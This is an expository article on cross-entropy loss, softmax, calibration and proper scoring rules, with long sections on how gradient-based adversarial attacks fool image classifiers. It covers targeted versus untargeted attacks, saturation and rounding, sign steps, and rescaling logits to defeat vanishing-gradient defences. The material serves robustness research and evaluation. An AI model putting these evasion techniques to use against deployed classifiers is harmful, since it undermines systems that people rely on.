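# Cross-entropy loss in classification: confidence in true and wrong classes, and the making of adversarial examples

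## Class scores, probabilities and the cross-entropy loss

Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a classifier's predicted probabilities fit the correct answers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as photographs into kinds of animal. During training, an algorithm adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the loss on examples that people have labelled with the correct class. The loss on one example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the labelled class. It is close to zero when that probability is close to 1, and it grows without limit as the probability falls towards zero. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023) point out in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* that most current learning algorithms for classification rely on this loss.

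An attacker can also use the loss to fool a trained classifier, by making small changes to an input that raise the loss on the correct answer until the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example.

### From an image to a predicted class

A neural network that classifies photographs as cat, dog or fox receives each photograph as a long list of pixel values. Its layers transform that list step by step, and the last layer outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. A logit can be negative and has no upper limit, so it is not yet a probability. For a photograph of a cat, the logits might be 4 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for fox.

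The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

where z_k is the logit of class k and p_k is its probability. The three exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities come out at 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. The predicted class is the one with the highest probability, here cat, and the model's confidence is 0.844. Softmax never changes which class comes first, because a larger logit always has a larger exponential.

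The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Adding 100 to all three logits changes no probability, and the ratio of the cat probability to the dog probability remains exp(4 − 2), or about 7.4. The logit margin is the true class's logit minus the largest logit among the other classes. It is 2 in this example, and a negative margin means an error. Rescaling the logits does change the probabilities. Dividing them by a temperature of 2 before softmax gives 0.629, 0.231 and 0.140, a flatter distribution with the same top class.

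Physicists had long used this formula as the Boltzmann distribution, but its name in machine learning comes from John Bridle, a speech recognition researcher. A common design at the time squashed each output separately into the range from 0 to 1, so the outputs did not have to add up to 1. In his 1989 paper *Training Stochastic Model Recognition Algorithms as Networks*, Bridle recommended a "normalised exponential" across the whole output layer. He called it softmax because it is a smooth version of picking the maximum.

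### The cross-entropy formula

For an image with a single correct label y, the loss is

CE = −ln p_y

The cross-entropy loss on the cat photograph is 0.17. For the same output, the loss would have been 2.17 if the label were dog and 3.17 if it were fox. The table compares cross-entropy loss in a two-class problem with the squared error and the count of errors, at several probabilities of the true class. The squared error is the square of the gap between that probability and 1.

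| Probability given to the labelled class | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Error count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | tie |
| 0.1 | 2.30 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.98 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 6.91 | 0.998 | 1 |

Every halving of the probability assigned to the correct class adds 0.69 to the cross-entropy, however small that probability already is. Squared error levels off near 1 as the probability approaches 0, so it barely distinguishes a probability of 0.01 from one of 0.001.

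Substituting softmax into the formula gives the loss in terms of logits, a form that Mao and colleagues also use:

CE = ln(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y))

If the loss on an example is below ln 2, about 0.69, the labelled class has more than half of the probability, so the prediction is correct. If the loss is above ln K, where K is the number of classes, the labelled class has less than 1/K of the probability, so some other class has more and the prediction is wrong. Between these two values, the loss alone doesn't determine whether the prediction is correct. With 1,000 classes, this range runs from 0.69 to 6.91.

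Labels need not be all-or-nothing. Suppose ten people look at a blurry photograph, and seven call it a cat and three a dog. The label is then a distribution q, with 0.7 on cat, 0.3 on dog and 0 on fox, and the loss is the average cost weighted by that distribution:

CE(q, p) = −Σ_k q_k ln p_k

With the probabilities from before, this comes to 0.77. The number splits into two parts:

CE(q, p) = H(q) + KL(q‖p)

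The first part, H(q) = −Σ_k q_k ln q_k, is the Shannon entropy of the labels, which measures how ambiguous they are. Here it is 0.61, and no model's loss can be lower than that. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ_k q_k ln(q_k/p_k), which is zero when the model's probabilities match the label distribution and positive otherwise. Here it is 0.16. For an ordinary single label (a "one-hot" label), q is 1 for one class and 0 for the rest, so the entropy is zero and the loss equals the divergence.

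Older papers can be confusing on this point. Bridle, for example, lists "cross entropy" among the names for the Kullback–Leibler divergence itself. The two quantities differ only by the entropy of the labels, which does not depend on the model, so the same weights minimise both in training.

Bridle also interpreted the one-hot formula by supposing that the network draws a class at random according to its own probabilities, instead of picking its top class. The chance that it draws the correct label for every training example is then the product of all the p_y. Maximizing this product, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimation, is the same as minimizing the sum of the −ln p_y.

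### Why the logarithm rewards honest probabilities

Like many formulas, the logarithm penalizes low probabilities on the right answer. It is also a proper scoring rule, a concept statisticians first studied in weather forecasting. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a forecast once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if every other report gives a higher expected penalty. Both definitions follow Waghmare and Ziegel's (2025) review, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*.

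Consider images of a kind that is a cat 70% of the time and a dog 30% of the time. A model that reports probability r for cat has an expected cross-entropy of

−0.7 ln r − 0.3 ln(1 − r)

The average loss is 0.611 for a reported probability r of 0.7, 0.693 for 0.5, 0.765 for 0.9, and 1.389 for 0.99. Setting the derivative of the average loss, −0.7/r + 0.3/(1 − r), to zero gives r = 0.7 as the only minimum. The general result follows from the split above, because the entropy part does not depend on the reported distribution and the divergence part is zero only when that distribution is the true one.

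Squared error, which weather forecasters know as the Brier score, is also strictly proper. In this example, its expected value is 0.21 at the honest report of 0.7 and 0.25 at 0.9. Cross-entropy penalises overconfidence more heavily. Moving the report from 0.7 to 0.99 adds 0.78 to the expected cross-entropy and 0.08 to the expected squared error.

An alternative loss, one minus the probability of the correct class, encourages overconfidence. Mao and colleagues list it as the mean absolute error. In the example its expected value is 0.7 − 0.4r, which keeps falling until r reaches 1. To minimise it, a model should give "dog" a probability of zero, even though the image is a dog three times in ten. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, make the same criticism of the linear score, which is the equivalent rule expressed as a reward instead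 of a penalty.

The error count, or 0–1 loss, is proper but not strictly proper. Any report above 0.5 produces the prediction "cat" and is wrong 30% of the time, so 0.51 and 0.99 do equally well. Minimising the error count directly is also computationally hard, so cross-entropy serves as a stand-in during training. Mao and colleagues proved that, for a family of models that contains the best possible predictor, the excess error rate is at most √(2 × the excess cross-entropy), where "excess" means the amount above the best achievable. This bound is fairly loose at moderate losses, so an excess cross-entropy of 0.02 still allows up to 20 percentage points of extra error.

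The hinge loss, used in an older kind of classifier called the support vector machine, is max(0, 1 − yf), where f is a raw score and y is a label of +1 or −1. The best score is f = 1 whether +1 is correct 70% or 95% of the time, so the score shows which class is more likely but not how likely it is. *Consistency and Finite Sample Behavior of Binary Class Probability Estimation* (2019) therefore calls the hinge loss unsuitable for estimating class probabilities. *Surrogate regret bounds for generalized classification performance metrics* (2015) makes the same distinction, and counts the squared, exponential and logistic losses as suitable; the logistic loss is another name for cross-entropy.

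Up to constants, the logarithmic score is the only differentiable proper score that depends only on the probability assigned to the outcome that occurred. José Bernardo published this result in 1979, and Waghmare and Ziegel give a short proof. It applies to three or more classes, since with two classes one probability determines the other and every score meets the condition. Cross-entropy on a cat image therefore depends on the probability of cat and not on how the remainder is divided between dog and fox.

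The rule is usually credited to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Rational Decisions* (Good, 1992, a reprint of a 1952 paper), he suggested a method for encouraging people to make accurate probability estimates and noted its connection with information theory. Credit for the wider idea of propriety is less settled. Waghmare and Ziegel credit Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit, and John McCarthy, for the first clear statement of the idea in 1956. Gneiting and Raftery trace it back at least to Good.

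### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives to the class it predicts, so each prediction has its own confidence. A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often its predictions are right, so calibration only makes sense over many predictions. If a calibrated model makes a thousand predictions at 0.8 confidence, about 800 of them are correct.

Calibration and accuracy are different properties. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) give the example of a predictor that reports the overall average for every input, which is calibrated but nearly useless. A model can also be highly accurate and still overconfident.

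The true class probabilities minimise a strictly proper loss, so minimising the loss produces a calibrated model if training can search over every possible predictor. Real training procedures search a restricted family, and the best predictor in that family may be miscalibrated, as an example from Błasiok and colleagues shows. Each input is a single number. Inputs of class 0 are spread evenly between −3 and 1, those of class 1 are spread evenly between −1 and 3, and the classes are equally common. Between −1 and 1, where the ranges overlap, the two classes are therefore equally likely. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its predicted probability of class 1 rises steadily through the overlap instead of staying at 0.5. At the input 0.9, the curve with the lowest cross-entropy gives class 1 a probability of roughly 0.79, although the true probability is 0.5. A constant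 prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated but would have a higher loss.

The same paper shows that a two-class predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no remapping of its outputs, such as replacing every 0.8 by 0.7, lowers its expected loss under a strictly proper rule. This expectation is over the whole population of inputs rather than the training set, which matters for networks large enough to memorise their training examples. On this account, whether a deep network is calibrated depends on its architecture, data and training.

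### The vocabulary of attacks

Calibration is measured as an average over the inputs a model normally receives. An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random, so a model that is well calibrated on ordinary photographs may still be badly calibrated on adversarial ones.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model misclassify it. The change can be too small for a person to notice. Mao and colleagues, citing 2013 work by Christian Szegedy and others, note that neural networks are substantially less accurate on such inputs. If x is the original image and δ the change to its pixels, the attacker submits x + δ.

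An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so the attacker looks for a δ that makes −ln p_y large, where y is the true class. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a chosen wrong class t, so the attacker looks for a δ that makes −ln p_t small. For the cat photograph, an untargeted attack succeeds if the output becomes dog or fox, while an attack with fox as its target succeeds only with fox. By the limits given earlier, a targeted attack has certainly succeeded if its loss is below 0.69, and an untargeted attack has certainly failed if its loss is still below 0.69. An untargeted attack can raise the loss and still fail, since lowering the probability of cat from 0.99 to 0.6 multiplies the loss by about fifty but leaves the prediction as cat.

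Without a limit on δ, the problem would be trivial because the attacker could substitute a picture of a fox. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest allowed change, measured in a stated norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 8/255 lets each value change by at most 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, so an L2 budget allows large changes to a few values or tiny changes to all of them. Budgets in different norms cannot be compared by number alone. In a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, changing every value by the full 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 12.

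Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a given attack. If a model classifies 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 400 of those, its accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy against that attack is 55%. A stronger attack within the same budget might make it misclassify 600, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the model's accuracy against the best possible attacker.

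An attacker's options also depend on their access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's weights and so can compute how a small change in each pixel affects the loss. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be the probabilities for every class or just the predicted class.

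## What the gradient formula shows about true and wrong classes

With white-box access, an attacker can calculate the gradient of the loss, which gives how steeply the loss changes with each pixel value. Changing the pixels in the direction of the gradient raises the loss, and changing them in the opposite direction lowers it. The pixels affect the loss only through the logits, so the attacker first calculates how the loss depends on the logits, then how the logits depend on the pixels.

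### The gradient at the logits

Under softmax, raising one logit increases that class's probability and reduces all the others. Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, gives the slopes, which for the true class's probability p_y are

∂p_y/∂z_y = p_y (1 − p_y)

∂p_y/∂z_k = −p_y p_k for every other class k

The loss is −ln p_y, and its slope with respect to p_y is −1/p_y. By the chain rule, the slope of the loss with respect to a logit is the product of the two. The factor p_y cancels, which leaves

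∂CE/∂z_y = p_y − 1

∂CE/∂z_k = p_k for every other class k

The gradient is therefore the list of probabilities minus the one-hot label. Its entries add up to zero because the probabilities of the wrong classes add up to one minus the probability of the true class. If the label is a distribution q instead of a single class, the gradient is p − q.

The cancellation matters to an attacker. An attack that reduced p_y itself, instead of raising −ln p_y, would slow down both when the model is confidently right and when it is confidently wrong, because the slope p_y(1 − p_y) is close to zero in both cases. Cross-entropy avoids the slowdown when the model is confidently wrong. If the true class has a probability of 0.018, the slope of that probability with respect to the true class's logit is only 0.018, while the slope of the loss with respect to the same logit is −0.982.

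### The gradient at the pixels

Each class's logit has its own gradient with respect to the image, written ∇z_i, with one entry per pixel. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the gradient of the loss with respect to the image as

∇CE = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

Since the wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_y, the terms can be regrouped by rival:

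∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the true class and one rival. The weight on each bracket is the rival's current probability, and the weights add up to 1 − p_y. For a targeted attack on class t, the attacker goes down the loss for t, so the direction is

−∇CE_t = Σ_{i≠t} p_i (∇z_t − ∇z_i)

and the weights add up to 1 − p_t.

The weights follow from the loss alone, so they hold exactly for any classifier that ends in softmax, and anyone who sees the output probabilities can read them off. The brackets depend on the network and the image. A change too small to see might close a logit gap of 10 in one network, while a change of the same size might barely move the logits in another. Two brackets can also point in opposite directions and partly cancel. The loss doesn't determine how large the brackets are, so only experiments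 can show whether an attack succeeds within a given limit on the size of the change.

### Weak starts and strong starts

Take an image with logits of 6, 2 and 0, where class 1 is the true class. The probabilities are about 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. An untargeted attack raises the loss for class 1, and the gradient of that loss at the logits is

(0.980 − 1, 0.018, 0.002) = (−0.020, 0.018, 0.002)

which has a Euclidean length of 0.027. A targeted attack towards class 2 lowers the loss for class 2 instead. The gradient of that loss is (0.980, −0.982, 0.002), with a length of 1.39. Both attacks push the first logit down and the second one up, but the targeted attack's gradient is about 51 times as long.

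If the attacker could change the logits directly by exactly the gradient, one untargeted step would narrow the gap between the first two classes from 4 to 3.96, while one targeted step would narrow it from 4 to 2.04.

The table follows the two attacks as the first two logits trade places and the third stays at 0.

| Logits | Probability of class 1 (true) | Probability of class 2 (target) | Gradient length, untargeted | Gradient length, targeted |
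|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 2, 0 | 0.980 | 0.018 | 0.027 | 1.39 |
| 5, 3, 0 | 0.876 | 0.118 | 0.17 | 1.24 |
| 4, 4, 0 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 3, 5, 0 | 0.118 | 0.876 | 1.24 | 0.17 |
| 2, 6, 0 | 0.018 | 0.980 | 1.39 | 0.027 |

The last row has the same lengths as the first, but swapped. The untargeted attack is weakest while the model is still right and reaches full strength only after the model is wrong. Nothing in the loss marks the point where the prediction changes. Past that point, the loss is roughly the wrong class's logit minus the true class's, so widening the gap by 1 adds about 1 to the loss, however confident the model already is in the wrong class. An untargeted attack that keeps running after it succeeds therefore tends to make the model more confident in the wrong answer.

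In the targeted attack, by contrast, the gradient is largest at the start, when the target class has almost no probability, and close to zero once that class has nearly all of it. At logits of 2, 6 and 0, the loss for class 2 is already down to 0.02, so it can't fall much further.

The same asymmetry appears in the pixels. In a two-pixel example, brightening the first pixel by one unit changes the three logits by 2, 1 and 0, and brightening the second changes them by −1, 1 and 1. At logits of 6, 2 and 0, the untargeted direction is (−0.023, 0.041) and the targeted direction is (−0.98, 1.96). Both attacks darken the first pixel and brighten the second, in nearly parallel directions, but the targeted direction is about 47 times as long.

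### The theorem on three regions

Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, proved a general version of the targeted case. They divide the possible outputs into regions by confidence:

| Region | Output | Gradient of the loss for the target class t |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A class r other than the target has a probability of at least 0.9 | Approximately ∇z_r − ∇z_t |
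| Middle | No class reaches 0.9 | A weighted sum of ∇z_m − ∇z_t over the other classes m, with weights adding up to less than 1 |
| End | The target class has a probability of at least 0.9 | Approximately zero |

The proof depends on which exponential dominates the softmax formula. At the start, the exponential of class r is much larger than the others, so the weighted average of all the class-score gradients is close to ∇z_r. At the end, the target's exponential dominates, so the average is close to ∇z_t, and subtracting ∇z_t gives a result close to zero.

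In the starting region, a step against this gradient both lowers the current class's score and raises the target's. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that this makes cross-entropy faster at the start than an attack that only raises the target's logit. The argument is sound where the two class-score gradients point in different directions, but if they point in similar directions, subtracting one from the other can leave a shorter vector, so the theorem doesn't guarantee an advantage on every image.

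The boundary at 0.9 is a convention, and the limits in the theorem are exact only as confidence approaches 1. The weights add up to 1 − p_t in every region, where p_t is the probability of the target class, so the gradient fades smoothly as p_t rises. The attack still has a tenth of its full weight when p_t is 0.9, and a hundredth when p_t is 0.99.

In the untargeted version, the classes swap roles. The gradient is nearly zero when the model is confident in the true class y, and it approaches ∇z_r − ∇z_y as the model becomes confident in a wrong class r.

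Ozbulak and colleagues trained a small network to separate points on an outer ring from points on an inner ring, then mapped the size of the gradient for an attack that moves points inwards. The gradient fell to zero once a point was well inside the target region. In a larger test, they attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs on a ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, for 250 steps with a fixed step multiplier. The cross-entropy gradient shrank as the attack went on. These measurements agree with the formula, as expected, because its weights are exact. They also show that the class-score gradients in these two networks did not grow enough to make up for the shrinking weights.

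### Saturation and rounding

Saturation has an exact part and a numerical part. The exact part is that the weights become tiny. With two classes and a logit gap of 10 in favour of the true class, the weight on the rival class is about 0.00005. This value is small but correct, and an attacker can multiply it by any number.

The numerical part comes from the way computers store numbers. A standard 32-bit number holds 24 significant binary digits. It can represent values as small as about 10⁻³⁸, but close to 1 it can only distinguish values about 10⁻⁷ apart. To avoid overflow, standard software subtracts the largest logit from all the others before exponentiating. A confidently predicted true class then contributes exactly 1 to the sum in the softmax formula, and the rivals together contribute e^(−m), where

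m = z_y − ln Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i)

This m is the gap between the true class and all its rivals taken together. With a single rival, it equals the logit margin. If e^(−m) is below 2⁻²⁴, adding it to 1 still gives 1, so the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1. Maaz derives the threshold for m as the number of significant digits times ln 2.

| Number format | Significant binary digits | Gap at which p_y rounds to 1 | True probability at that gap |
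|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 5.5 | 0.996 |
| 32-bit | 24 | 16.6 | 0.99999994 |
| 64-bit | 53 | 36.7 | 1 − 10⁻¹⁶ |

In 32-bit arithmetic, a class's confidence rounds to 1 when its logit exceeds that of a single other class by about 17. With 999 other classes with equal logits, the margin has to reach about 23.5. In bfloat16, a short number format common in machine learning, a confidence of 99.6% already rounds to 1.

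Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) named this failure Softmax Collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, where they found that it stopped networks from learning. The loss and the true class's gradient entry, p_y − 1, both become exactly zero. They also point out that scaling up all the logits by a constant factor lowers the loss on correctly classified examples without changing any prediction, so a network can reach such gaps without becoming more accurate.

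The gradient entries of the wrong classes can stay nonzero after the true class's entry has rounded to zero. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the example of logits 9, −9 and −9, with class 1 as the true class. The exact gradient is about −3.0 × 10⁻⁸ for the true class and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each wrong class. Standard 32-bit software returns zero for the true class but keeps the small positive values for the wrong classes, because it computes those without adding anything to 1. As a result, the entries no longer add up to zero.

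The attacker's computed gradient is therefore small and also points in the wrong direction, because the term that lowers the true class's score is missing and only the terms that raise the other classes' scores remain. In the two-pixel image, with logits of 9, −9 and −9, the correct direction is proportional to (−3, 4), but the computed one is proportional to (1, 2), so the attack brightens the first pixel when it should darken it.

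The gradient entries for the rival classes reach zero at a much larger gap, which Barron and colleagues put at about 88 in 32-bit arithmetic. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 103, which is right for hardware that keeps the smallest numbers a 32-bit format can hold. Ozbulak and colleagues assume that the whole gradient becomes zero in this format once its largest entry falls below about 10⁻⁸. That threshold is too high, since the rival classes' entries in the example above are close to that size and stay nonzero well below it.

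Rounding can spoil an untargeted attack before the first step, while the model is still right, which makes the model look more robust than it is. A targeted attack on the same image starts normally, because rounding the true class's probability to 1 only changes its weight from 0.99999997 to 1. Rounding interferes with the targeted attack only when the target class is about 17 ahead, long after the model has made the error. An attacker who suspects saturation can therefore target each wrong class in turn.

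### What the sign of the gradient repairs

Many attacks with an L∞ budget keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel moves up or down by the same amount, whatever its slope. In the two-pixel image with logits of 6, 2 and 0, the untargeted direction (−0.023, 0.041) and the targeted direction (−0.98, 1.96) both become (−1, 1), and the 47-fold difference in length disappears. A tiny gradient, if computed correctly, is then as useful as a large one, so the untargeted attack no longer starts slowly.

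The sign of zero is zero, so a pixel whose gradient entry is zero doesn't change. In the two-ring experiment, taking the sign enlarged the area where the attack had a usable gradient, but Ozbulak and colleagues still found a patch in the middle of the target region where the gradient was exactly zero.

Taking the sign can make rounding errors more harmful, because it turns a meaningless entry of 10⁻⁸ into a full-sized step. With logits of 9, −9 and −9, the two-pixel image should get a step of (−1, 1) but instead gets (1, 1). If each step changes a pixel by 0.1, the correct step would narrow the gap to class 2 by 0.3 and the gap to class 3 by 0.4. The attacker's actual step narrows the gap to class 2 by only 0.1 and leaves the gap to class 3 unchanged.

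Barron and colleagues instead compute the true class's entry as −e^(−m)/(1 + e^(−m)), which never subtracts two numbers close to 1 and stays accurate up to a gap of about 88. Maaz found that for extreme logits, such as 10³⁰⁸ and −10³⁰⁸, a PyTorch translation of their softmax returned the right probabilities but undefined gradients, and fixed this with a small change. Barron and colleagues designed their formula for training, but it would also give an attacker the right gradient signs at the logits where standard software loses them. The gradients would still be tiny, so an attack that uses their raw values would need a very large step multiplier.

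Taking the sign also discards the differences in gradient size between pixels, as Ozbulak and colleagues note. Under an L∞ limit, this matters little for a short step, because each pixel has its own limit and the attacker does best to change every pixel by the full amount, even where the slope is shallow. Under an L2 limit, the pixels share one total, and changing them all equally wastes part of it on those with shallow slopes.

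### Rescaling changes the weight on each rival

The attacker can also divide the logits by a temperature before computing the loss. The predicted class stays the same, but at a temperature of 2, a gap of 18 becomes 9, safely below the 32-bit threshold. Croce and Hein tried this on a classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. With the original logits, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and a standard attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant made the same attack much stronger. Later audits found that several supposed defences had relied on vanishing gradients of this kind.

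Rescaling also changes the direction of the attack, because it shifts weight between the wrong classes. For two wrong classes with logits a and b, the ratio of their weights is exp((a − b)/T), where T is the temperature. The table shows the effect on an untargeted attack when the logits are 6, 2 and 0. The last column includes the division by the temperature, which also shrinks the gradient.

| Temperature | Total weight on rivals | Share of class 2 | Share of class 3 | Total weight divided by temperature |
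|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0003 | 98% | 2% | 0.0007 |
| 1 | 0.020 | 88% | 12% | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.156 | 73% | 27% | 0.078 |
| 4 | 0.371 | 62% | 38% | 0.093 |
| 10 | 0.549 | 55% | 45% | 0.055 |

At low temperatures the attack focuses on the wrong class with the highest logit, while at high temperatures it spreads its effort over all the wrong classes, including those with no realistic chance of overtaking the true class. This hardly matters with three classes, but with 1,000 most of the effort could go toward classes that have no such chance. No temperature is obviously correct, because the wrong class with the highest logit now may not be the easiest to reach within the perturbation budget.

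In this example, the last column peaks at a temperature of about 3.2. Yu and colleagues derive the condition for this peak and recompute it at every step of their attack, because they reason that rounding errors do the least damage when the correct signal is largest. Once an untargeted attack has succeeded, however, their analysis shows that lowering the temperature keeps strengthening the main term until the true class's exponential becomes too small to store. Their theory covers only the size of the rounding error relative to the signal, so it doesn't show that the resulting mixture of rivals is the best one to pursue, which depends on the brackets in the formula.

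### A higher loss is not always an error

Even a perfectly computed gradient only helps the attacker to raise the loss, and a higher loss need not mean a wrong answer. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, his doctoral thesis, Robey (2024) gives an example with two possible outputs. With ten classes, and class 1 as the true class, it works out as follows:

| Output | Probability of class 1 | Probability of class 2 | Each of the other eight | Loss | Prediction |
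|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0 | 0.71 | Wrong |

Suppose one allowed change to the image leads to output A and another leads to output B. An attacker who picks the change with the higher loss chooses A and reports that the attack failed, although an adversarial example was available. The contrast grows with the number of classes.

Both losses in the table fall in the undecided range between ln 2 and ln 10 (about 2.30). If any change within the budget raises the loss above ln 10, then the change with the highest loss must also cause an error. The example can therefore mislead only an attacker whose highest achievable loss is below ln 10. This is more plausible for a model trained to resist attacks than for an ordinary one, but how often it happens would have to be measured.

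The example also does not show that gradient steps usually move towards outputs like A. With logits of 6, 2 and 0, 88% of the weight on the wrong classes goes to the stronger one, which favours an output like B. The risk of an output like A is greater when many wrong classes have similar probabilities, because the attack then raises all of them together.

Robey explains the mismatch by noting that cross-entropy is an upper bound on the error count. This bound holds when the logarithm is in base 2, but can fail with natural logarithms. Output B is an error, which counts as 1, and its loss is 1.03 in base 2 but only 0.71 in natural logarithms. A defender can rule out an error by pushing the bound below 1, but raising the bound does not guarantee an attacker an error, because the error count can stay at zero.

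The logit margin, z_j − z_y, doesn't have this problem. For a fixed wrong class j, its gradient is ∇z_j − ∇z_y, with a weight of 1 regardless of the model's confidence, and several attack losses that avoid saturation use this margin. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) consider its largest value over all wrong classes and all allowed changes to the image. They proved that if this value is positive, the change that achieves it produces an adversarial example, and that otherwise none exists within the budget. But an attack that climbs the gradient may stop at a peak below the true maximum, so its failure to find a positive value doesn't prove that the model is robust on that image.

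## How training drives the true class towards certainty

In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability rounds to exactly 1 when its logit exceeds the others by about 17. Ordinary training can produce gaps of that size, because cross-entropy on the training set often keeps falling as the logits grow.

### Why the loss may have no lowest point

With unlimited data, the expected loss is lowest when the predicted class probabilities match the true ones, such as 0.7 for cat on a kind of image that shows a cat 70% of the time. But if a finite training set contains only one such image, labelled cat, the loss on that image is −ln r, where r is the predicted probability of cat, and it falls until r reaches 1. Most training sets contain each image once, so a network flexible enough to fit every image separately can keep lowering its loss by raising the predicted probability of each image's label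 towards 1.

Ignoring rounding, softmax gives the true class a probability of exactly 1 only when its logit exceeds the others by an infinite margin. For two classes, if that margin is m, the loss is ln(1 + e^(−m)). In a linear classifier, where each logit is a weighted sum of the inputs, doubling the weights doubles every margin.

| Weights multiplied by | Margin | Probability of the true class | Loss |
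|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.9999999 | 0.0000001 |

The predictions are the same in every row, so accuracy does not change. A dataset is linearly separable if some linear classifier gets every training example right. Scaling up that classifier lowers the loss on every example, and the total loss approaches zero without reaching it. Scaling the weights has a larger effect in deeper networks. In a three-layer network with no offsets and with ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by eight.

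A single training error can stop the growth. Suppose ten examples have a margin of m and an eleventh has a margin of −m. The total loss is

10 ln(1 + e^(−m)) + ln(1 + e^m)

which is lowest at m = ln 10, or about 2.3. The model's confidence is then 10/11, exactly its accuracy. So the same loss gives calibrated confidence when the model cannot fit every label, and drives confidence towards 1 when it can. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *h-calibration*, cite many experiments in which minimising a proper scoring rule still produced miscalibrated predictions, and they blame overfitting to finite data.

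### Where gradient descent goes

When the loss has no lowest point, the outcome depends on the training algorithm. The basic one is gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step against the gradient. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved where it ends up for a linear classifier with no intercept. They assume separable data, a fixed and sufficiently small step size, and a smooth, decreasing loss whose slope shrinks exponentially at large margins, as the slope of the logistic loss does. From any starting point, the weights after t steps are

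w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every dataset and otherwise grows no faster than ln ln t. The direction of ŵ is the one a support vector machine would choose, because it puts the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

The growth is logarithmic because the gradient shrinks as the weight grows. With a single example and a single weight w, each step adds about e^(−w) to the weight, so each further unit of growth takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the one before.

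The exponential also explains the direction of the weights, because eventually only the examples closest to the boundary affect it. An example with a margin of 5 contributes about 150 times as much to the gradient as one with a margin of 10, and doubling the weights raises that ratio to about 22,000.

Ignoring constants, the theorem gives these rates for almost every separable dataset:

| Quantity | Rate | Change between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000 |
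|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 1/t | Falls by a factor of 1,000 |
| Length of the weight vector | ln t | Doubles |
| Shortfall from the largest possible distance to the boundary | 1/ln t | Halves |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes late training as a period when the weights mostly grow in size, while slowly rotating towards the maximum-margin direction.

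In a linear classifier, the smallest L2 change that flips a prediction is the absolute value of the score divided by the length of the weight vector. Doubling the weights doubles both, so every row of the first table describes an image at the same distance from the boundary, even though the confidence rises from 0.881 to 0.9999999. The rotation of the weight vector does help the defender, since it moves the boundary away from the nearest training examples, but it is very slow.

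Soudry and colleagues extend the theorem to several classes with softmax and cross-entropy. Their result depends on the algorithm. In a small test with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, training reached zero error but did not approach the maximum-margin direction. The result also depends on the loss. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) found that losses with heavier tails need not lead to the maximum margin. They also proved that, for a linear model with the exponential loss, increasing the step size to offset the vanishing gradient shrinks the shortfall from the maximum margin at a rate of ln t/√t.

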